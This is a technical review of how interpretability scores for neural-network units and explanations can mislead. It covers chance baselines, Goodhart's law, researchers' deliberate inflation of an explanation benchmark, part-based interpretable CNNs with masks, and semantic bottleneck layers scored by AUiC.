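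*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which deals with networks for tabular data, states what chance would look like. It measures how surprising each match between a unit and a concept is, compared with the matches of other units. A unit's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of the unit's total surprise. If no unit prefers any concept, the probability that the share for a given concept reaches s is

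(1 − s)^(C − 1)

where C is the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, a share of 0.05 or more has a probability of 0.6%, which looks impressive. But under the same assumptions the largest of the 100 shares averages 0.052. For a concept chosen in advance, 0.05 would be notable, while for the best of 100 it is what chance produces.

Such formulas assume independence, and real concepts overlap. One can avoid the assumption by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best concept and threshold, where there is nothing to find. Shuffling the labels gives each picture the outlines from another picture. Alternatively, one can replace the trained network with random ones of the same design. Méloux and colleagues recommend the following estimate:

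p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of controls and k is how many of them score at least as high as the real network. If 3 of 100 random networks have at least as many unique detectors as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty controls are enough to get p below 0.05, provided none scores as high as the real network.

Comparing against shuffled labels tests whether the units match concepts better than chance. Comparing against random networks tests whether training contributed to the match, since an untrained network can still pass on the colours and textures in its input. The second test can be much harder to pass. Méloux and colleagues found that every layer of the language model BERT predicted a review's sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than randomised layers. Testing an interpretability regularizer requires an even stricter comparison,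 with a network trained using the same regularizer on shuffled task labels. If that network scores as high, the regularizer produces the score by itself, whether or not the network has learned anything useful.

The score itself can also include a correction. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes a version of IoU that penalizes the kind of overlap a random activation would have.

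The simplest precaution is to choose the concept and threshold on one half of the pictures and compute the score on the other. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a related check, which draws many new datasets from the original pictures with replacement and names the unit again on each. If the name is "wheel" on 55% of them and "car" on 30%, it is unstable. A stable name can still be wrong, because with a score that favours large concepts, the lamp-shade channel could be named "painted" every time.

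### What the score leaves out

An interpretability term acts on some part of a network, and training can move information elsewhere. A unit's IoU depends only on its highest activations. Suppose a unit has values of 8 to 10 on wheels, which take up 0.5% of positions, and values of 3 to 5 on cat faces, which take up another 2%. If only the wheel activations are high enough to count, the unit's IoU with "wheel" can be perfect even though the next layer receives both signals. A regularizer that restricted only the unit's highest activations to one concept would raise the score but leave the unit polysemantic.

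A causal test for this is to set every value below the cut-off to zero and check whether the network still works. If accuracy collapses, the network depends on activity that the score doesn't cover. Another test is to train a small classifier on only the unscored activations or units. If it does the task almost as well as the full network, the labelled units account for little of what the layer contains. This second test can't replace the causal one, because it measures information that the network may not use.

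Causal tests can also mislead, because a test that only removes units can miss a concept that the network stores twice. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example with an input X that is 0 or 1, two units A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. But forcing either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that both have a role.

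Training can also raise a score by reducing the number of active units. If 128 of a layer's 512 units match a concept, the share is 25%. If a regularizer permanently silences 256 of the others and the score counts only active units, the share rises to 50%, although no unit has become clearer. Repetition can also inflate the score, since a layer in which every unit detects dogs has a share of 100% but covers only one concept. Evaluators can prevent both kinds of inflation by comparing networks with the same number of units, counting silenced units in the total, and listing the concepts covered.

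Dead units can also distort the IoU directly. A unit that always outputs zero has a cut-off of zero, and the published formula keeps ties, so taken literally it includes every pixel in the unit's region. The unit's IoU with a colour is then the share of pixels that have that colour. For an average colour this is 9%, which is high enough to classify the dead unit as a colour detector. The same happens to any unit that is active in fewer than 0.5% of positions and zero elsewhere, and a regularizer that favours rare activations will create more such units. Code that discards ties would give dead units empty regions instead.

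### When optimising a proxy harms the goal

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made this precise with a simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here, the goal G could be how well people understand a network's units, and the measure M could be the interpretability score. The discrepancy between them, ξ, would then be everything else that moves the score, such as lucky matches or unused detectors. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest M.

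The outcome depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, extreme discrepancies are rare and optimisation helps. With variances of 4 for G and 1 for ξ, average G rises by about 0.8 for each one-point increase in the minimum M required. As that minimum rises, M gradually stops predicting G among the candidates that remain, but average G keeps improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case.

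In the weak case, the goal G levels off while the measure M keeps rising, as happens when G lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy ξ follows an exponential distribution. In the strong case, further optimisation harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen when ξ follows a power law with more extreme values than G, because the top candidates are then mostly those with a huge discrepancy. They estimate that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

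Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that ξ is independent of G. In one of their examples, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, and raising M drives the average goal towards zero. Interpretability scores could behave like this, because adding a wheel detector raises the number of unique detectors only if no unit detects wheels yet, so a muddled network has more to gain from the trick than a clear one. The model doesn't show how common this is, because learning how ξ behaves would require independent measurements of understanding. It also describes picking from existing candidates, while gradient descent builds a network to suit the score.

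There is some evidence that a measure can track human judgment less well the longer it is used. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select sentences as supporting evidence. It ranks them by a score that combines answer correctness with the overlap between the selected sentences and those chosen by people. Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Over successive 12-month windows of submissions, the correlation between the ranking score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative.

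This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from ten real systems with five raters for each. A falling correlation also doesn't show that explanations got worse, since the correlation would also fall in the benign case once every system on the leaderboard scores well.

### Gaming an explanation score, and optimising one honestly

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately inflated a common score for explanations that highlight the 10% of words that matter most to a text classifier. The score, called comprehensiveness, is the drop in the classifier's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words. If a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

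A review with words missing doesn't look like a normal review. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to tell apart whole reviews, highlighted words on their own, and reviews with the highlighted words cut out. They then wrapped the classifier in a simple procedure:

1. For a whole review, return the original classifier's answer.
2. For highlighted words alone, return 100% confidence in the label they support.
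3. For a review without its highlighted words, return 0% confidence in that label.

| How the explanation chooses words | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights inside the model) | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients (sensitivity to each word) | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around the review) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

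The classifier's F1 score on whole reviews was 92.4 both before and after wrapping, and the explanations stayed the same. Yet random highlighting scored higher in the wrapped version than any method did in the original. The inflated scores fell short of the maximum mainly because the second model sometimes misidentified the kind of text it was given.

Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a test meant to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with random words masked, to predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The explanation used no other information from the classifier. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy on it, compared with the classifier's 92.5%. Under the rule they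 applied, an explanation was flagged if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so this one escaped detection.

Like the unused detectors, the wrapper adds a part that affects only the score. Hsia and colleagues built it by hand and did not show that gradient descent would find it. But a loss that included comprehensiveness would reward any step toward such a wrapper, as long as the network could tell cut texts from whole ones.

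Zhou and Shah take the opposite side. They suggest that if a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, one could search for the explanation with the best score instead of designing explanations by intuition and hoping they score well. They did this for a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measures how well the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. Their search ranks the words one at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. Even when it kept only one, it beat LIME on the combined metric and ran more than ten times faster.

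The table gives the results on the four metrics that the search had not optimised:

| Metric | Searched explanation | LIME | Deleting one word at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that flip when the top word goes (higher is better) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words to delete before the decision flips (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
| Rank agreement with the effect of deleting each word (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
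| Steady rise in confidence as words return (higher is better) | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

The searched explanation scored best only on the share of words to delete, but it was never far behind LIME. Random explanations scored best in the last row, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that metric. They also added noise to the rankings, because an explanation that relied on flukes should deteriorate quickly. On two metrics, the searched explanation deteriorated slightly faster than the others but still scored better than they did.

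In their hardest test, they gave reviews random labels and inserted matching words, such as "terrible" or "excellent", or whole sentences, so that a classifier had to rely on the insertions. The searched explanation and LIME both found all the single words. When sentences were inserted for only one label, the searched explanation found 92% of the inserted words and LIME found 84%. With sentences for both labels, the searched explanation found 67% and LIME found 72%.

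Optimising a metric can give decent explanations, provided the classifier is fixed. Training with an interpretability regularizer is closer to what Hsia and colleagues did, because it also changes how the classifier behaves, though without any intent to cheat. Zhou and Shah's argument that any metric can serve as a definition, and vice versa, still applies. Designers who put IoU into a loss have made it their definition of a clear unit, so they need other evidence that the definition is good. Zhou and Shah would look for a measurable benefit in practice, such as people finding more of a model's errors.

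### Scores that miss a wrong description

Anyone who switches to a different kind of score should check that it can detect a bad description. Oikarinen and colleagues offer two sanity checks for this. For some of their 18 scores, the table gives the percentage of units whose score dropped noticeably in each check. To pass, a score needs more than 90% in both columns.

| Score | What it measures | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
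|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Overlap divided by combined size | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | How closely activation follows the concept | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Recall | Share of the unit's active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than one without | 52.8% | 100.0% |
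| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs where unit and concept agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between ranks instead of values | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Correlation on selected inputs | Correlation on 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Recall can't penalise a description that is too broad, while precision, inverse AUC and mean activation difference often fail to penalise one that is too narrow. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* uses inverse AUC, so its significance test doesn't protect against names that are too specific.

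Correlation passes on a uniform sample of inputs but fails when half the sample is made up of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Oversampling these inputs makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in highly scored descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units. On units with a known meaning, correlation's score for ranking right descriptions above wrong ones also fell from 0.877 to 0.661 when the sample was biased this way.

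Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one input out of 10,000 and a unit detects it perfectly. Doubling the number of labels by adding random ones cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.9999, which is too small a drop to count. When units and concepts were active on more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels lowered every score except recall by enough to count. This matters for regularizers that make units fire less often, because a unit that never fires would still have an accuracy of 0.9999 in this example.

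Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passes but depends heavily on a unit's average activation, which a regularizer may well change. The checks alter only the labels, not the network. IoU can pass them, but the number of unique detectors based on it still rises by 100 if someone adds 100 detectors that the network never uses.

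## Filters trained to mark a single object part

Unlike unused detectors, which are an artificial example, the interpretable convolutional network is a published method, and its developers ran enough comparisons to show where much of its higher score comes from. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to make each filter in the upper layers of an image classifier respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the method and tested it without its central component, a loss that acts on each filter separately. Both versions learn from ordinary class labels, without labels for where the animals' parts are.

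### Templates with one peak

The loss compares each activation map with a set of templates, which are grids of numbers the same size as the map. A 14-by-14 map has 197 templates. Each of the map's 196 positions has a template whose values peak there, and the remaining template is negative everywhere and represents an image without the part.

A template with its peak at position μ has the value

t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

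at a position d steps from μ, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Here n is the width of the map, τ is a small constant and β is about 4. On a 14-by-14 map the value is τ at the peak, 0.71τ one step away and 0.14τ three steps away. It turns negative at the fourth step and stays at −τ from the seventh. The positive area is a diamond of 25 positions, unless the edge of the map cuts it off.

To see how well a map x fits a template T, one multiplies each activation by the template's value at the same position and adds up the products. The loss turns this sum into a probability, p(x|T) = exp(Σ x·t) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all the maps add up to 1. The filter loss is then

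filter loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

with the first sum over templates and the second over maps. Apart from the minus sign, this is the mutual information between maps and templates, which measures how far knowing the map settles which template it matches.

The method first assigns each filter the category whose images activate it most. On images from that category, training raises the filter's activity around the highest point of its activation map and lowers it farther away. On all other images, training lowers the activity everywhere. The method adds the filter losses, weighted by λ, to the ordinary classification loss, as other interpretability regularizers do.

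### What the two entropy terms reward

Zhang and colleagues show that the filter loss splits into three pieces:

filter loss = −H(T) + H(peak or blank | map) + average H(position | map)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is a constant. The second is the uncertainty about whether the map matches a template with a peak or the blank template, which is small when the filter is active for one category and inactive for the rest. The third is the uncertainty about where the peak is, which is small when the map has a single peak.

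With the published settings, all 197 templates are equally likely in advance, so H(T) is log₂ 197, or 7.6 bits. If every map fits exactly one template, the other two pieces are zero and the loss reaches its minimum of −7.6. If a filter responds equally to an animal's head and its leg, each map with a peak fits two templates equally well, which adds about one bit of uncertainty about position and raises the loss to about −6.6.

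Neither entropy measures whether the peak falls on the same part from one picture to the next, so a filter that marks the head in one picture of a cat and a leg in another can satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues assume that shapes which recur all over an object are usually textures, and that a pattern which occurs only once is therefore more likely to be a part. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what correlates with being a part. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless describes the filter loss as measuring how well a filter fits an object part. Under that description, the same formula is both the training target and the measure of the result.

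### A mask that deletes the rest

The method's second component, a mask layer, works independently of the loss. After a filter computes its activation map, the mask layer finds the highest point, multiplies the map by the template that peaks there, and sets all negative results to zero. This leaves only the activity inside the diamond around the peak. The layer does this both during and after training, on pictures of every category.

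Suppose a cat's head covers 100 pixels, and a filter marks 60 of them plus 60 pixels of a leg. Its IoU with the head is 60 / (100 + 60) = 0.375. If the filter's activation is highest on the head and the leg is outside the mask's diamond, the mask removes the leg activation and the IoU rises to 60 / 100 = 0.60. The filter's weights are the same, and it still responds to both parts before the mask is applied.

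The next layer receives only the masked map, so the rest of the network can't use the leg activity in this picture. But in a picture where the leg activates the filter more than the head does, the mask will keep the leg and delete the head. The filter would still be polysemantic, although the mask keeps only one part in each picture.

### Part scores and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues adapted network dissection to score the filters. They kept the 0.5% cut-off but computed each filter's IoU with each labelled part separately for each picture. They counted a filter as matching a part in a picture if the IoU exceeded 0.2. To get a filter's part interpretability, they took the pictures that show its best-matching part and calculated the share in which the filter matches that part.

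They tested four networks on VOC Part, a dataset with outlines of the body parts of six kinds of animal. In the binary task, a network has to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images, and the table gives averages over the six kinds.

| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, interpretable | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40% | 93.93% |
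| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66% | 95.39% |

The part scores rose for every combination of network and animal except VGG-S on sheep, where the score fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

Zhang and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.2 as much stricter than the 0.04 of network dissection. Two regions of equal size must share a third of their area to reach 0.2, but only 7.7% to reach 0.04. But the part score is more lenient in other ways. Unlike network dissection, it never penalises a filter for marking something in a picture without the part. The parts are also large. One of a cat's five parts is the whole head, including eyes, ears and nose.

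VGG-16's accuracy fell by only 3.27 percentage points, but its error rate more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%. The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the picture, though those results vary widely. They were more accurate than the ordinary networks at telling all six animals apart. With the standard loss for choosing one class out of several, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier. They didn't test this, and the gain could instead come from an extra convolutional layer that the ordinary networks in this comparison lack.

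The larger problem is that the part scores use the activation maps after masking, and only the interpretable networks have masks. This can help them in two ways. The mask removes stray activity, as in the example of the cat. It can also lower a filter's cut-off, because activations the mask has deleted no longer count toward the top 0.5%. Weaker peaks in other pictures then exceed the cut-off, so the filter marks something in more pictures.

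One could measure this effect with little extra work by scoring the interpretable filters before applying the mask, or by masking an ordinary network's maps just before scoring them. Training a network with the mask but without the filter loss would separate the effects of the two. The part-score results include none of these controls.

### The mask without the loss

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the mask alone, but scored them on a different measure, location instability. It is based on the idea that if a filter always marks the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the animal's head shouldn't vary much between pictures. For each filter, they took the 100 pictures with the highest activations, measured the distance from the peak to a labelled landmark such as the centre of the head, and divided it by the picture's diagonal. Location instability is the standard deviation of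 this distance, averaged over landmarks and filters, so a lower score is better.

Each interpretable network stacks two of the special layers. The table gives the results for both, along with a fairer baseline that has an extra ordinary layer. ILSVRC Animal-Part is a second dataset, with 30 kinds of animal.

| Layer and dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
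| AlexNet, top layer, VOC Part | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M, top layer, VOC Part | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S, top layer, VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16, top layer, VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-16, lower layer, VOC Part | – | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| VGG-16, lower layer, ILSVRC Animal-Part | – | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

In the top layer, the mask alone produced nearly all of the improvement in stability. For VGG-16 it did slightly better than the full method, though differences of 0.001 or 0.002 are too small to favour either. This is also the layer where part scores nearly doubled in AlexNet and VGG-M. If the filter loss adds so little to the stability of these filters, it may have added little to their part scores too.

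In the lower layer, the loss contributes more than the mask. The mask accounts for 0.005 of the total improvement of 0.013 on VOC Part, and 0.006 of 0.024 on ILSVRC Animal-Part. On the second dataset, the full method had lower instability than the mask alone for all 30 animals, which is unlikely to be due to chance. So the loss does have an effect of its own, but little of it shows in the top layer. This may be because the top layer's inputs have already passed through a mask, so each input map is already a single patch and the loss may have less to improve.

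The mask can't directly lower location instability, because it doesn't move the map's highest point. The top-layer filters must therefore peak in more consistent places, because of their training or their input. This is better evidence than the part scores, but it doesn't prove that each filter marks a part. The pictures are crops around the animal, so a filter that always peaked near the centre of the crop could also keep a fairly steady distance from the head. Scoring such a filter would be a useful control.

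### Purity and single-filter accuracy

As further evidence for the loss, Zhang and colleagues report purity, the share of the filters' activity before masking that lies where the mask is positive. On VOC Part, adding the loss to the mask raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S.

This evaluation is circular because the mask is the same template used in the loss, which rewards activity where the template is positive and penalises it where the template is negative. A filter that peaked on the head in one picture and on the tail in the next could still have a purity of 1. The share of activity outside the mask is more informative. Even after training with this loss, 43% of the activity in VGG-16's filters lies in regions the mask removes, so the filters are much less localised than the masked maps suggest.

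The loss also made filters more selective for a single category. In a VGG-16 trained on all six animals, the average peak activation was 948.9 for a filter's own category and 81.5 for the others, a ratio of about 12 to 1. With the mask alone, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, or about 3 to 1. With a different classification loss, the ratios were 21 to 1 with the filter loss and 11 to 1 with the mask alone. This selectivity is again close to what one of the entropy terms rewards.

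Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a single filter could classify pictures. They labeled a picture as a bird if the filter's highest activation exceeded a threshold, which they set for the best accuracy. Averaged over filters, accuracy rose from 68.7% in the ordinary AlexNet to 75.1% in the interpretable one, and from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16. This improvement would help someone who wants to use a filter as a detector. However, the loss trained filters to stay inactive on pictures outside their category, so the test partly measures what the loss optimized. The test also measures how well filters detect birds as a whole, not their parts.

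Still, the method is far from the crudest kind of circularity, because the part outlines were never used in training. They are privileged information in Zhou and Shah's sense. A filter that peaked sharply on the grass behind every cow could satisfy the loss and get a part score close to zero. The large rise in scores means that the masked maps overlap animal parts better than the ordinary maps do. It is unclear how much of this improvement the filters learned and how much came from the mask.

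Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the available measures are weak, and they call the choice of metric "still an open problem". They point out that IoU with named parts undervalues a filter that consistently marks an unnamed region, such as the place where the torso joins the tail. Location instability avoids this problem but fails for animals such as snakes, whose head and tail are never a fixed distance apart. The researchers also acknowledge that their method assumes one object per picture, suits only high layers and can't represent textures.

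### Parts of other shapes

*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), with Zhang as corresponding author, identified a limitation that the loss and the scores share. The filters could represent only parts in "ball-like areas", and the earlier metrics could evaluate only such parts. The filters have this limit because the templates all have one compact peak. A filter that reliably marked the sky, or the whole outline of a bird, would count as a failure under both the loss and the scores.

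Shen and colleagues' own regularizer uses no templates. It sorts the filters into groups and rewards high correlation between activation maps within a group and lower correlation between groups. To score the result, they compute the share of a filter's region that falls on each labelled part or on the background, and take the entropy of those shares. A filter with 90% of its region on the head and 10% on the torso gets 0.33, while an even split gives 0.69. A filter that marks very few pixels can easily be consistent, so they compare networks at equal coverage of the picture. In that comparison, their filters were more consistent than those of both the ordinary and the earlier interpretable networks.

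They also included a random control, made by swapping an ordinary network's activation maps between pictures. The ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than these shuffled maps. This leaves plenty of room for a regularizer to help, although an average over all filters can hide a minority of clear ones, like the airplane unit in VGG-16. The accuracy figures extend the earlier ones to a newer design. On the binary VOC Part task, the original method lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 97.77% to 93.30%, and the new one to 96.90%.

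Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* that a hard constraint like the mask can limit what the network can represent. They replace it with penalties that leave the maps intact. One penalty is the average distance of a filter's activity from its centre. Another uses a soft version of 1 − IoU to make filters in the same group active in the same places.

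Without a mask, a higher score must come from the filters. Varshneya and colleagues checked this on artificial pictures, where they knew all the concepts. Each picture contained two shapes, either squares, circles or triangles, in red, blue or green, giving 15 concepts (three shapes, three colours and nine combinations). They trained a small network only to detect whether a square was present. With their penalties, its second layer had detectors for 14 of the 15 concepts, compared with 10 under ordinary training. The penalties used no concept labels, so they gave the network no direct help in finding circles or colours. But the test favours the penalties, because every concept in these pictures is a compact shape, which is what the distance penalty rewards. When the training labels specified both shapes and colours, the network found the concepts very well with or without the penalties.

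### One class for each filter

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained each filter to respond to one class instead of one object part. The class selectivity regularizer acts on the same property. They added a gate, with a value between 0 and 1, for each pair of filter and class. In some rounds of training, they multiplied the filters' outputs by the gates for the picture's true class, so the network had to recognise a plane, for example, using only the filters whose gates for "plane" were open. A penalty kept most gates closed. The network ran without gates in the remaining rounds and after training.

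For each filter, their score takes the highest mutual information between the filter's average activation and the presence of any one class, then averages this over filters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.160, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. The score uses the same class labels that trained the gates, so the rise mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

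A removal test gives stronger evidence. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with gates above 0.5 for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters most active on planes. Training with gates makes a class's filters sufficient for recognising it but doesn't directly require them to be necessary, which is what the removal test checks. The comparison is imperfect because the filters most active on planes need not be the ones an ordinary network relies on most.

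Liang and colleagues also compared single filters with animal outlines that were not used in training. For cats, the average IoU rose from 0.382 to 0.467. This is a fair outside check of whether a filter marks the animal and not its surroundings. However, the two networks differed in the number of frozen layers as well as in the gates.

The method did much worse when another group ran it. In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-18 on three datasets, and the gated network had a lower mutual information score than the ordinary one on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the gated network scored 0.132 with 83.0% accuracy, while the ordinary one scored 0.191 with 95.2% accuracy. Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the large loss of accuracy suggests that their settings didn't suit the gates. Even so, the method's gain is fragile, since it reversed with a different network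 and training recipe.

An early version of their own method also chose filters by the true label, so the network could get the label from which filters were switched on, without using the image. The loss for that part of the training quickly fell to zero. They fixed this by choosing the filters according to the network's own prediction. Liang's gates also depend on the true label, so they may allow the same shortcut, although it couldn't inflate the accuracy of the final network, which runs without the gates.

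In the rerun on CIFAR-10, removing a class's filters from the gated network still cut its accuracy from 83.0% to 65.9%, so the filters had a role tied to their class even though their mutual information score was lower than an ordinary network's. The choice of score matters just as much for part filters. Guo and colleagues also measured the grouped filters of Shen and colleagues, which scored 0.067, about a third of the ordinary network's score. A filter that marks the eyes of cats, dogs and horses alike can mark that part very consistently and still provide little information about the class.

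## Layers trained to match named concepts or to use one channel at a time

Zhang and colleagues trained their part filters without part labels. Other researchers assign each channel a named concept and train it on labelled examples, or make the channels compete, hoping each will specialise. Losch and colleagues built layers of both kinds.

### Two kinds of semantic bottleneck

Losch and colleagues insert a narrow layer, called a semantic bottleneck, into a trained network, so that the later layers receive only what passes through its few dozen channels. Their networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, assign each pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. The photographs and labels come from the Cityscapes dataset.

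In the supervised kind, 59 channels stand for parts, such as a car's wheel or a person's hair, and 11 stand for materials, such as brick. Losch and colleagues picked these 70 concepts from an extended version of Broden because they seemed relevant to streets. Each channel computes a weighted sum a_k of the incoming channels at one location. A function called softmax turns these sums into probabilities, and the loss is small when the labelled concept c gets a high one:

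p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j) and concept loss = −log p_c

Parts and materials each have their own softmax. The bottleneck is first trained on Broden's images with the rest of the network fixed. It is then frozen while the later layers adapt to it on street photographs.

The unsupervised kind uses no concept labels. It divides every a_k by a temperature T before the softmax, and training lowers T from 1 to 0.01. If two channels have a_k values of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but practically 1 and 0 at T = 0.01. After training, the channel with the largest a_k outputs 1 and the others output 0. Some versions place several groups of channels side by side, with one active channel per group. The bottleneck and the later layers train together on the ordinary task loss.

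Losch and colleagues checked whether the later layers could work with only one active channel per group. They measured segmentation accuracy as the average IoU between the predicted and correct classes. When they replaced the trained probabilities with ones and zeros in an early layer with four groups, accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%. In the same layer trained with an entropy penalty instead of a falling temperature, it fell from 74.0% to 36.7%. This check uses no concept labels, so it is good evidence that the falling temperature trains the network to work with one active channel per group. It doesn't test whether the channels correspond to anything a person would recognise.

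### What AUiC counts

The area that Losch and colleagues use to score a layer, mentioned earlier, is called AUiC, the "area under inspectability curve". If m_k is the highest mean IoU that channel k reaches with any concept, and ξ is the threshold, the formula is

AUiC = (2/K) ∫ (number of channels with m_k ≥ ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

K is the number of channels. A channel with m_k = 0.6 counts at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, so it adds 0.1 to the integral. A channel below 0.5 adds nothing. The formula therefore simplifies to an average over channels:

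AUiC = average of 2(m_k − 0.5), with negative values set to zero

If I is a channel's IoU inside the concept and J its IoU outside, then m_k = (I + J)/2 and the channel's credit is I − (1 − J). For a small concept, J is close to 1, so the credit is only slightly less than the ordinary IoU. If every channel in a layer has a mean IoU of 0.6, the layer's AUiC is 0.2, so an AUiC that looks low beside a mean IoU can describe the same layer.

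Because AUiC starts at a mean IoU of 0.5, it gives no credit to inactive channels. For example, if a concept covers 1% of the pixels, an empty mask has I = 0 and J = 0.99, so its mean IoU is 0.495. A mask placed independently of a concept also scores no more than 0.5 on average, so AUiC avoids giving credit for chance overlap with a concept chosen in advance. However, it takes the best match over many concepts and cut-offs, so some credit can still come from chance.

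AUiC also does not depend on which concept a supervised channel was trained to match. The channel trained on "hair" matched "person" slightly better, so it gets its score for "person". Since the intended concept is known for these channels, overlap with that concept would be a stricter score.

### Each kind does best on the labels it learned from

Losch and colleagues scored their layers on three sets of labels. On Broden, the supervised layers raised AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 in the late layers and outscored every other layer tested. On the 19 Cityscapes classes, the unsupervised layers raised AUiC from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 in a middle layer and from 0.1 to 0.6 in a late one. Losch and colleagues conclude that unsupervised bottlenecks improve inspectability much more effectively than forcing chosen concepts onto a network.

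That conclusion depends on which labels are used for scoring. The supervised channels are trained on labels from Broden, while the unsupervised layer is trained on the whole network's task, which is to predict the Cityscapes classes. With about 20 active channels and 19 classes to distinguish, an easy solution is to give each class roughly one channel. A layer that merely held the network's final answers would have an AUiC above 0.7 on this test, because the ordinary PSPNet's answers have an average IoU of 77.6% with the correct classes. The score of 0.6 may therefore mean that the layer has nearly finished the task, which would reveal little about how the network reached its answers.

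In his doctoral thesis, *Improving trustworthiness of deep learning via inspectable and robust representations* (2024), Losch says that studies of semantic bottlenecks use pixel-level concept annotations both for training and for measuring inspectability. The loss for the unsupervised layers uses no concept annotations, but the class labels serve much the same purpose.

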